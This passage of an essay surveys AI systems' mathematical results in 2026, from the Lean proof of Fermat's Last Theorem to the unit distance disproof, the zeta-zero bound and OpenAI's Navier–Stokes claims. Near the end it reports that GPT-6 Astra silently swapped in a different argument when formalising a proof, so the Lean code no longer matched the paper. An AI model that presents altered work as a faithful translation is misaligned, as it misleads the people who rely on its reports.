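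Another Pharos project came closer to theory-building. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch had related bounds for two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about a kind of billiards. Bosch suggested that both might fit a common framework. Within an hour, Pharos wrote a manuscript that unified them and included the definition that made the framework work. The two mathematicians said that Claude Fable 5.1 alone had failed to find one. A human had the idea of looking for a framework, so the case is only partial evidence that AI can build theory.

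### How much weight the comparisons can bear

The builders of these systems made or collected all the comparisons in the table and chose which ones to publish. Without a count of the failures, five successes are weak evidence of how often the systems work. Liu acknowledges that the notes are biased towards the author's own research and that the field still lacks rigorous ways to evaluate such agents.

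Outside tests suggest a real but smaller effect. In the October round of First Proof, ProofCouncil, which also used other companies' models, solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did from a single prompt, while MerLean solved three fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Ju and colleagues report that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved five of the six problems on the 2025 olympiad when run in a loop of checking and refining, and did far worse without it.

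The harness can matter a great deal outside mathematics too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with a standard harness, the model scored 62.7 per cent on a test made up of unfamiliar games. R&D World reported that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. Losing track of earlier reasoning could do as much harm in a long proof, but the games do not test that.

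### Where more computing stops helping

Liu and colleagues say that extra workers and time help when a path to the solution exists and the system only has to find it. If the solution needs an idea that no single call to the model would propose, the system keeps returning to the same ideas and accumulates shallow results. Repeated attempts have the same problem when p, the chance of success per attempt, is zero or close to it.

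Their example supports the new-ideas view less than it seems to. Danus was working on a conjecture about foliations in three dimensions. It divided the problem into five classes and solved three with a method the experts had not expected, but got stuck on the other two, which the experts considered easier. An expert then suggested the foliated minimal model program, a set of techniques that the expert and others had recently developed, and Danus finished the proof. Danus had got stuck because it failed to pick a suitable tool from the literature, not because it failed to invent one.

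*FrontierMath Erdős* gives a rough idea of how much extra spending helps on open problems. The model solved two of the 68 problems with a limit of $300 or 72 hours on each, so the whole test could cost at most $20,400. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, the total reportedly rose to five, so spending about 11 times as much yielded two and a half times as many solutions.

If every problem had the same 2-in-68 chance of being solved for each $300 spent, 11 times the budget should have solved about 19. The much lower total suggests that most of the remaining problems were far harder for the model than the two it solved first. The calculation is rough because the numbers are small and the extra attempts may have used different methods or concentrated on a few problems. It also doesn't show whether the unsolved problems were impossible for the model or just very expensive to solve.

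Success on contest problems rises more smoothly. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's score rose by about five or six percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled, up to 256. The score showed no clear plateau, but each equal gain took twice as many additional attempts as the one before. The test checked final answers, so it doesn't show how quickly the returns would fall for proofs.

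In proof checking, some gains from more computing do level off. OSVerify, the stricter checker used for the Manin constant, has one agent that splits a proof into parts and proposes errors, and another that decides which errors are real. Splitting the proof into finer parts helps it catch more bad proofs, but two levels of splitting bring most of the gain. Having the second agent vote more times also helps.

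Liu reports what share of invalid proofs different methods reject when each may wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of valid ones. All the methods use the same fairly weak open-weight model.

| Method | Putnam problems | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 62.3% |

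OSVerify did better than voting at every computing budget tested, so the organisation of the work has an effect separate from the amount of computing. The Danus comparison could not isolate this effect. The extra reinforcement learning allowed the same accuracy with about a quarter of the computing, though it helped much less on the research problems. Even the best version missed more than a third of the invalid First Proof solutions.

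A stronger model does not always make up for a weaker checking method. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of the Manin proof over 12 rounds of checks, but OSVerify found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Training on variants while solving

The systems described so far learn from a failed attempt only by writing notes, and the model's parameters stay fixed. AlphaProof, by contrast, trained on variants of a problem with reinforcement learning, which changed its parameters before it returned to the original problem.

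Practising on variants of a statement is meant to raise a model's chance of proving it on each attempt, rather than the number of attempts. If that chance is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have about a 1 per cent chance of success. If practice raises it to one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a proof. Practice helps only if what the model learns from the variants carries over to the original statement.

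This is close to learning something lasting from failure. AlphaProof did it in 2024, so by mid-2025 it was a known method. A laboratory that applied it to research problems with more computing would be scaling it up rather than introducing a new method.

Later systems surpassed AlphaProof's olympiad results with other methods. Ju and colleagues describe Aristotle, which combines a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning and reached gold level in 2025. Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. Archon, which Ju and colleagues built, runs a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a harness that plans and writes Lean code. It translated existing proofs of two First Proof problems into Lean for about $1,200 and $750, with a one-sentence human hint on one of them. These results don't show that training on variants has lost its value, and it might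 still help with problems where general models make no progress.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026 Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the agents worked:

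1. Humans supplied a one-line statement of the theorem.
2. Agents broke the known proof into smaller statements and arranged them in a shared tree.
3. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it.
4. Agents proved the statements in parallel, and Lean checked each proof.
5. The theorem counted as proved when no open statement remained beneath it.

The run took 11 days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of code. Humans sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics or other Lean code. The agents often overestimated how long their work would take. On the fifth day, they still planned one to three weeks to finish an important theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. They also made mistakes. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another agent found a counterexample before it was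 used.

Anthropic's team then recompiled everything outside the platform, and two independent checking tools accepted the result.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot complete very long arguments because their errors accumulate. The agents relied on two pieces of engineering, a reliable check at every step and many copies working in parallel. But the main ideas came from mathematicians. The proof followed the argument of Wiles and Taylor as presented in a later survey, and it adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The agents found some of their own ways around technical obstacles, usually by using standard results from elsewhere in mathematics.

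The result is also narrower than a mathematician's version would be, because the agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact repeats. A human-led project at Imperial College London, funded until 2029, is building a more general and readable library by a different route.

So engineering was enough to write out a known proof in full detail. Solving an open problem also requires finding the argument, which the Fermat run did not test.

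## Individual open problems solved in 2026

When an AI system solves an open problem, the decisive idea may come from an overlooked paper, the person who wrote the prompt, a search through many candidates, or the model's own reasoning. The source varied considerably among the AI results of January to August 2026.

### The Erdős problems of January

Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, runs a website that tracks the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 AI systems solved several that the site still listed as open, but some of these already had solutions in the literature. In those cases the decisive idea belonged to an earlier author, whether the model had found the paper, learned it in training or worked out the argument again.

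Other solutions were new, but Bloom considered the problems much easier than Erdős's famous ones. He noticed that some people had begun to assume that all Erdős problems were trivial problems nobody had bothered to attempt, so on 16 April he published a list of ten serious ones. The list included the unit distance problem, for which OpenAI announced a solution on 20 May.

### The unit distance conjecture

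In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid, suitably scaled, gives n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but only slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for every ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

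An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of its nine authors.

Erdős's grid works because of how numbers factor. Each grid point (a, b) represents the number a + bi, where i² = −1. Among these numbers, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is at distance 1 from zero. Primes that factor this way produce unit distances, and combining several produces more. From any point of a large grid there are 8 steps of length √5, 16 of length √(5 × 13) and 32 of length √(5 × 13 × 17). Each new prime doubles the number of steps but makes them longer,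 which requires a grid with many more points.

The model replaced the numbers a + bi with larger number fields. A number field is a system of numbers formed by adding roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions, and its degree is the number of components each number has (two for a + bi). In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose number fields of ever higher degree 2f in which one ordinary prime, the same for all of them, breaks up into f pairs of mirror-image factors.
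2. For each pair, choose how to divide k factors between its two members. There are k + 1 ways to do this, which gives (k + 1)^f combinations in all.
3. These factors need not be actual numbers in the field. But the combinations fall into h classes, where h is the field's "class number", so at least (k + 1)^f / h of them share a class. Comparing these with one another produces actual numbers, and dividing each by its mirror image gives a number at distance exactly 1 from zero.
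4. In well-chosen fields h is at most r^(2f) for some constant r, so a large enough k leaves exponentially many such numbers.
5. Plot all the numbers of the field that have a fixed denominator and a bounded size. Adding one of the numbers from step 3 moves a point by exactly one unit, often onto another point of the set.

The resulting set has at most A^f points, and twice its number of unit distances is at least B^f, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. The exponent is therefore at least about log B / log A, a constant greater than 1. With the sample values that Alon and colleagues chose, this constant is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is enough because any constant above 1 refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, followed up with *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Others have since worked on better constants, as in *Optimizing Explicit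 Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

### How much of the counterexample was new

Most of the ingredients were old. The fields in step 1 come from a 1964 theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, and mathematicians had already used such fields to build codes and pack spheres. The sorting argument in step 3 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007. According to Alon and colleagues, a novel ingredient was letting the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about points in the plane.

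Sawin explains that that step was hard to see because the obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger field and use more and more primes. This gives Erdős's bound again for every fixed field, so nothing suggests that a bigger field would help. The bound improves only when the primes stay fixed and the field grows. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

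The decisive idea seems to have come from the model. OpenAI says the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the presentation. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and found that most of it was attempts to construct a counterexample, although nearly all experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through a wide range of ideas, then worked out the crucial one methodically. One passage suggests that high degree, normally a nuisance, might be a source of counterexamples.

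People then improved the proof. The model had used many primes with one choice per pair, and Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough. Another delicate part of the argument could be simplified by using a stronger theorem already in the literature.

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Checks in Lean followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formal proof of 14,831 lines, and a separate one by a system called Aleph Prover has about 33,000. Both assume the same two older results about class field towers instead of proving them, so the Lean checks confirm the new argument but not those two results.

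The nine mathematicians agreed the result was important but differed on how original it was. Shankar thought it showed models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". Bloom called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own, and was a little less impressed once he learned it was a counterexample. A proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample introduced none. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that the model's paper did not cite closely related work. If a person had written it, readers would assume the author did not know of that work, but a model trained on the literature is in some sense familiar with all of it.

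Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing AI had proved the conjecture, which he thought might mean that "it would be all over for mathematicians very soon". He was relieved to learn AI had disproved it. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

To explain his relief, he proposed a measure of how difficult a proof is to find. Suppose experts can reconstruct a proof in time t when given hints that take k bits to write down. Experts without the hints could try every possible string of k bits, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. Ten bits of hints correspond to about a thousand tries, and 40 bits to about a trillion.

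Gowers thought the unit distance proof needed only a few hints. The first is to look for a counterexample, which is only one bit of information but is worth more because almost everyone believed that none existed. The second is to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of distinct distances would have needed a much longer sequence of hints, because it drew on several surprising ideas. He described this comparison as wild speculation.

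If a model has to guess all k bits blindly, its chance of success per attempt, p, is about 2^−k. Gowers expected any remaining gap between people and AI to be a matter of degree, which fits the scaling view better than the new-ideas view.

A week after the announcement, human researchers adapted the idea to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). But it may not be of much more use in this part of geometry. Sawin tried to extend it to distinct distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both cases.

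### More than two thirds of the zeta zeros

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. Partial results show that at least some fraction of them do. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that this fraction is above zero, Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that it is at least one third, and Brian Conrey raised the bound to two fifths in 1989. Since 2020 the record had been five twelfths, a little over 41.6 per cent. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2 per cent.

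The proof starts from work that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and deduced that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they are not repeated. He calculated the same quantity in two ways, one from the prime numbers and one from the zeros. He needed the hypothesis only for the calculation from the zeros, because zeros off the line can contribute negative terms. Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston and two colleagues later made explicit that the calculation from the primes works without the hypothesis.

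Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, handles those negative terms with linear algebra. The argument uses a symmetric matrix whose entries can be computed from primes alone, although it also has an interpretation in terms of zeros. Let N be the number of zeros in some range, s the number of distinct zeros on the line, and p the number of pairs off the line (such zeros come in mirror-image pairs). Apart from a negligible error, the first version of the argument runs:

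1. Each zero on the line gives the matrix at most one positive eigenvalue. Each pair off the line gives at most one positive and one negative. The number of positive eigenvalues, n₊, is therefore at most s + p.
2. A pair off the line counts as two zeros, so N is at least s + 2p.
3. Together these give s ≥ 2n₊ − N. Any positive eigenvalues beyond N/2 therefore force zeros onto the line.
4. If the eigenvalues add up to S and their squares to Q, at least S²/Q of them must be positive. If S is 10 and Q is 20, for example, at least five are positive.
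5. The primes give S = N and Q = 4N/3, in suitable units. Hence n₊ is at least 3N/4, and s is at least N/2.

This puts at least half of the zeros on the line, which already beat the record. The final version replaces step 4 with a sharper inequality that treats zeros on and off the line differently. It gives

s ≥ 4N − 2(N − 2p) − 4p − 4N/3 = 2N/3.

The terms with p cancel, so the bound holds however many zeros lie off the line. A better choice of test functions raises the bound from two thirds to 67.25 per cent.

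### The turn in the transcript

Anthropic says the work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, which lasted a day and a half, one instance of Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, other instances working on separate tasks. Sumner mostly sent encouragement and left the mathematics to the model.

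Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the annotated transcript of the subagent that produced the bound of one half. On the evening of 3 August, the coordinating instance listed seven new directions and wrote separate briefs for several subagents. It asked subagent E2 to count the matrix's negative eigenvalues, because having few of them would limit how many zeros could lie off the line. It also asked E2 whether this could lead to a new proof that a positive fraction of zeros lie on the line. The brief did not mention Montgomery or the idea of counting positive eigenvalues.

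| Time (UTC) | What the subagent did |
|---|---|
| 21:29 | Received the brief |
| 22:18 | Concluded that the negative count is zero wherever anyone can compute it, so there was "nothing to fit" |
| 22:31 | Added to a script a column that gives a lower bound on the number of positive eigenvalues |
| 23:33 | Read results for primes up to a million, with no negative eigenvalues |
| 23:48 | Wrote out the argument for one half, under the heading "The dual use of inertia" |
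| 00:48 | Listed ways the result could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new" |
| 01:03 | Returned its report and asked for referees |

The formula in the 22:31 column is the one in step 4 of the proof, but it was then only one of several diagnostics. Over an hour later, the subagent used it to count zeros on the line instead of limiting the number off the line. It also recognised that the calculation with primes was Montgomery's. In a check on 639 known zeros, it noted that the primes up to 100 were enough to show that at least 41 per cent were on the line, and the primes up to a million at least 92 per cent.

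The coordinating instance replied that it expected the result to be wrong. Other subagents refereed the proof, and a second subagent, E2-pairs, found the sharper inequality the next morning. Anthropic later sorted the subagents by role, crediting only these two with core ideas and listing 30 as attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused.

This is unusually good evidence that no human supplied the idea, but doesn't show how the model reached it. The session file contains none of the model's private reasoning, and the subagent wrote almost nothing in the 37 minutes before the argument appeared. Claude also wrote the explanatory notes in the transcript. The subagent made no web searches, so everything it used from the literature came from its training, the brief or the files of earlier subagents.

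The run also shows how repeated attempts can help. A series of failures led to a useful question, which led to a result that nobody had asked for in that form. E2 made use of the failed attempts by first reading earlier subagents' files, and then found that one subagent had misinterpreted its own calculation.

### Was the zeta result a new idea?

Alpöge and a fellow Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, checked the proof and related it to earlier work, and Conrey and Goldston examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another Anthropic staff member, Eric Easley, produced a Lean proof. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* (2026) reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine later confirmed the bound by a different and more intuitive route, then obtained new results. He compared Claude to heavy machines that dig up a treasure, and human mathematicians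 to archaeologists who want to know how it got there.

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said the result supplied a "new real idea" that the problem had needed. Anthropic described it more modestly as a combination of earlier results, and singled out the step of treating zeros on and off the line together. These descriptions are compatible. Montgomery had already done the calculation with primes, and Enrico Bombieri had related negative eigenvalues to zeros off the line. Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had identified the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow from removing it. Claude removed it with a new inequality for matrices and a new way to read a known sum, which counts as a new mathematical idea by the definition used here, though a small one.

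The paper shows that no argument using the same information about the zeros can prove that more than about 68.2 per cent of them are simple. The method would also work for certain other functions for which the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is false, so it cannot prove the hypothesis itself. Anthropic said in August that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof, and the November proof is a separate result.

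### Objects that anyone can check

In other cases the answer is a single object that is much easier to check than to find. The objects AI found in 2026 include a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a Hadamard matrix of order 668.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. A computer algebra program can check a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place.

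A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians believe such tables exist for every multiple of four, and 668 was the smallest for which none was known. A program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the table, far too many for a blind search. A standard approach builds the table from four blocks of 167 rows, where each row in a block is a shifted copy of the block's first row. That leaves 668 signs to choose, which still allows a huge number of combinations, but few enough for clever search methods to be useful.

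For objects like these, the decisive idea may be the pattern that narrows the search, which human mathematicians may have designed long ago. Nobody can tell from the finished matrix who or what found it, or how. The method is clearer for a Ramsey theory result from April. The Decoder reported that a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem by combining code from language models with formal verification and SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Humans designed that combination, so the result is stronger evidence that a good division of labour helps than that a model can produce original ideas.

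The reported complex structure on the six-sphere would be a different sort of result, because it calls for a new construction. The six-sphere is the six-dimensional analogue of the surface of a ball. The question is whether patches of complex coordinates can cover it and fit together smoothly, as they do on an ordinary sphere. The octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, provide a structure that looks right at each point but fails a further condition needed for the patches to fit, so a solution would have to use a different one. Mathematicians have announced proofs of both answers, so a result here needs much more careful checking than a matrix does.

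### OpenAI's ten results and unpublished work

In August OpenAI introduced its Astra model with ten solutions to problems of varying difficulty. One objection was that key ideas in the solutions came from unpublished human work. This is a more serious charge than missing citations. Readers can search the literature for an idea that a model has failed to credit, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance proof, but they have no comparable way to find an idea that existed only in a draft, a talk or a private conversation.

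If the objection is right, the model only completed or wrote up somebody else's solution, and the results are weak evidence that it can find new ideas. But similarity alone would not prove the objection, because mathematicians often discover the same argument independently, especially when earlier papers have laid the groundwork. Deciding between the two explanations would require dated copies of the human work, the prompts, and some record of what the model had seen in training. The zeta transcript provides only part of this, though most AI results come with less.

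### Low-hanging fruit

Another objection is that AI may have solved problems that were easier than their reputation suggested. Litt calls such problems "low-hanging fruit" and gives two possible reasons why people missed them. Those who work on a problem may have settled on the wrong approach or the wrong belief about the answer, or the solution may need knowledge from an area that few of them know.

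Both causes apply to the unit distance conjecture. Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to find the counterexample: a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, a belief that other number fields were worth exploring, and enough knowledge of class field theory. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Wood goes further and believes that if someone had assembled the right experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's counterexample.

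Her point is fair, but it assumes that somebody tells the experts which answer to look for, which was the most valuable hint in Gowers's sequence. Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had already thought about the problem. Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to solve it, warned that "it's always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious". There were many ways to set up the construction, and he found it intimidating even when he knew the answer. He thought AI systems might have an edge because they can work on this kind of problem for longer without being overwhelmed.

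The zeta bound fits the objection less well. Goldston, Suriajaya and others had been working for years on the obstacle that Claude removed, and they knew the relevant number theory better than anyone. Everyone expected the true fraction to be higher, so wrong beliefs about the answer did not hold them back either. Specialists in number theory may still have overlooked a fairly short argument from linear algebra, which would be Litt's second cause.

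The objection about selection is harder to answer. Litt observed that the best autonomous results had come from running models on whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solved. Wood added that a published success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The January solutions and the unit distance proof are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a problem chosen in advance. In the zeta run, the model did not solve the problem it was given, but it did solve a related one.

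Even if the objection is correct, it does little to support the new-ideas view. More training and more test-time compute can provide breadth of knowledge and patience, so the more overlooked problems there are, the stronger the case for scale. Litt thought it unusual for a well-known open problem to be solved by a clever argument without new theory, though he suspected that people were about to find quite a few more such problems. AI had so far had little impact in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry.

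Results on Epoch AI's collection of open problems gave the sceptics some support that summer. When The Decoder reported on the collection in August, AI had solved two of its problems but none in the two hardest categories, "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough". In May, Gowers had expected progress to continue rather than plateau. He thought AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss, in hindsight, as easier than they had looked.

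## Mass results and Millennium Prize problems

AI produced far more results in September 2026 than before, and some concerned the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had previously solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The table lists the main claims and the checks reported by late November.

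| Claim | Date | What is public | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a smooth force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Paper and Lean proof | Lean confirms the theorem, but the Lean proof differs from the paper |
| Progress on 372 open problems (OpenAI) | 6 October | 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for 42%; 3 withdrawals and 14 repairs by 10 October |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; Exponential Time Hypothesis false (OpenAI) | 26 October | The model's written output | Experts could start reading in late October |
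| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | No proof | Five physicists have the proof |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | A readable but incomplete argument | No complete proof to check |
| Riemann hypothesis, also for Dirichlet L-functions (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Lean proof only | Several independent checkers accept it |

### Navier–Stokes with a force

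The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force. Without viscosity they become the simpler Euler equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in a finite time.

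The official prize problem has four versions. Proving A or B means showing that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Proving C or D means showing that some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown, in unbounded space (C) or periodic space (D). On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of C and D.

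Almost any flow satisfies the equations for some force, because rearranging the first equation gives f. But if the velocity blows up, the force normally does too. It is hard to find a singular flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes such a flow, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin while its core shrinks and speeds up.

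Human mathematicians devised the strategy. Most specialists had been looking for singularities with computer simulations, which they turned into proofs by bounding the errors. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers in his 2021 thesis, and by 2023 he and his former adviser, Diego Córdoba, had used it to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they built an infinite sequence of "layers", each a solution with no singularity, and combined them into a cascade that does have a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so the remaining step was to find a cascade with a smooth total force.

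Two groups using AI appear to have taken that step within weeks of each other. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, working in a personal capacity, started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme and used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After most of a year of slow progress, they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force by 22 August. They announced it 12 hours before OpenAI's result. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, Tao said that night their method did not seem far, in principle, from Navier–Stokes.

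Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. If Fefferman and Buckmaster are right about where the main idea came from, the proof fits the prediction that AI will complete known strategies, although no human had managed to complete this one.

### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

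By OpenAI's account, the work went as follows:

1. On 1 September OpenAI researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. Some groups of agents tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others looked for a breakdown.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force.
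3. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler proof.
4. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to other groups.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours.

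The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude used for its August bound on the zeta zeros. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars.

The much harder result came with both a huge increase in test-time compute and a new model, so it is weaker evidence for the scaling view than it would be if only compute had changed. OpenAI had been training the new model only since 28 August, described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further-trained version during the run. OpenAI would have to run an older model with 10,000 agents, or the new one with far fewer, to separate the two effects.

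The staff's decisions mattered too. They assigned separate groups to each possible answer, so nobody had to guess which one was right. The rumours also suggested that problems of this kind were within reach. Those rumours were partly wrong, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium problem. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which would have given them access to the published human work.

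### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products in their project, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was published. The company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It acknowledged that the pair were first with their result on the Euler equations with a force, and pointed out that its own result was for the equations without a force.

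If drafts from the project influenced the model's training, the model might have learned part of the missing step from Buckmaster and Alpöge, which would make its own contribution smaller. The two Euler results differ, which is evidence against simple copying, but the drafts could still have helped the model with the technique. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use a laboratory's tools for unpublished work.

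Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes theorem both as a paper and as a Lean proof. Mathematicians looking for the new ideas will read the paper, but Lean has checked only the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match.

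The problem can arise whenever an AI system translates a proof into Lean and the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an invalid proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that silently used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore verified the theorem but not the argument the model was given.

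One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof is in a lemma about reversing a certain differential operation on functions of two periodic variables. Such a function is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and the reversal can magnify wave k by a factor of about 1 + |k|. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function. Wave k then contributes at most a constant times

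(1 + |k|)^−(m+4) × (1 + |k|)^m × (1 + |k|) = (1 + |k|)^−3,

and these contributions have a finite sum. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 derivatives and a series with exponent −4. It therefore proves a weaker bound than the paper claims. A second mismatch concerns the pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore much better supported than its published explanation, which still needs ordinary peer review.

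Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Like the theorems on proof search, this is a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how often translations of real papers fail. The line-by-line comparison is better evidence of that, but it covers only two examples from one proof.

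### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. (Other counts differ slightly; Understanding AI gives 706 results.) Litt and Wood had objected to earlier successes because nobody knew how many failures lay behind them. This time OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was

372 / 4,000 = 9.3 per cent.

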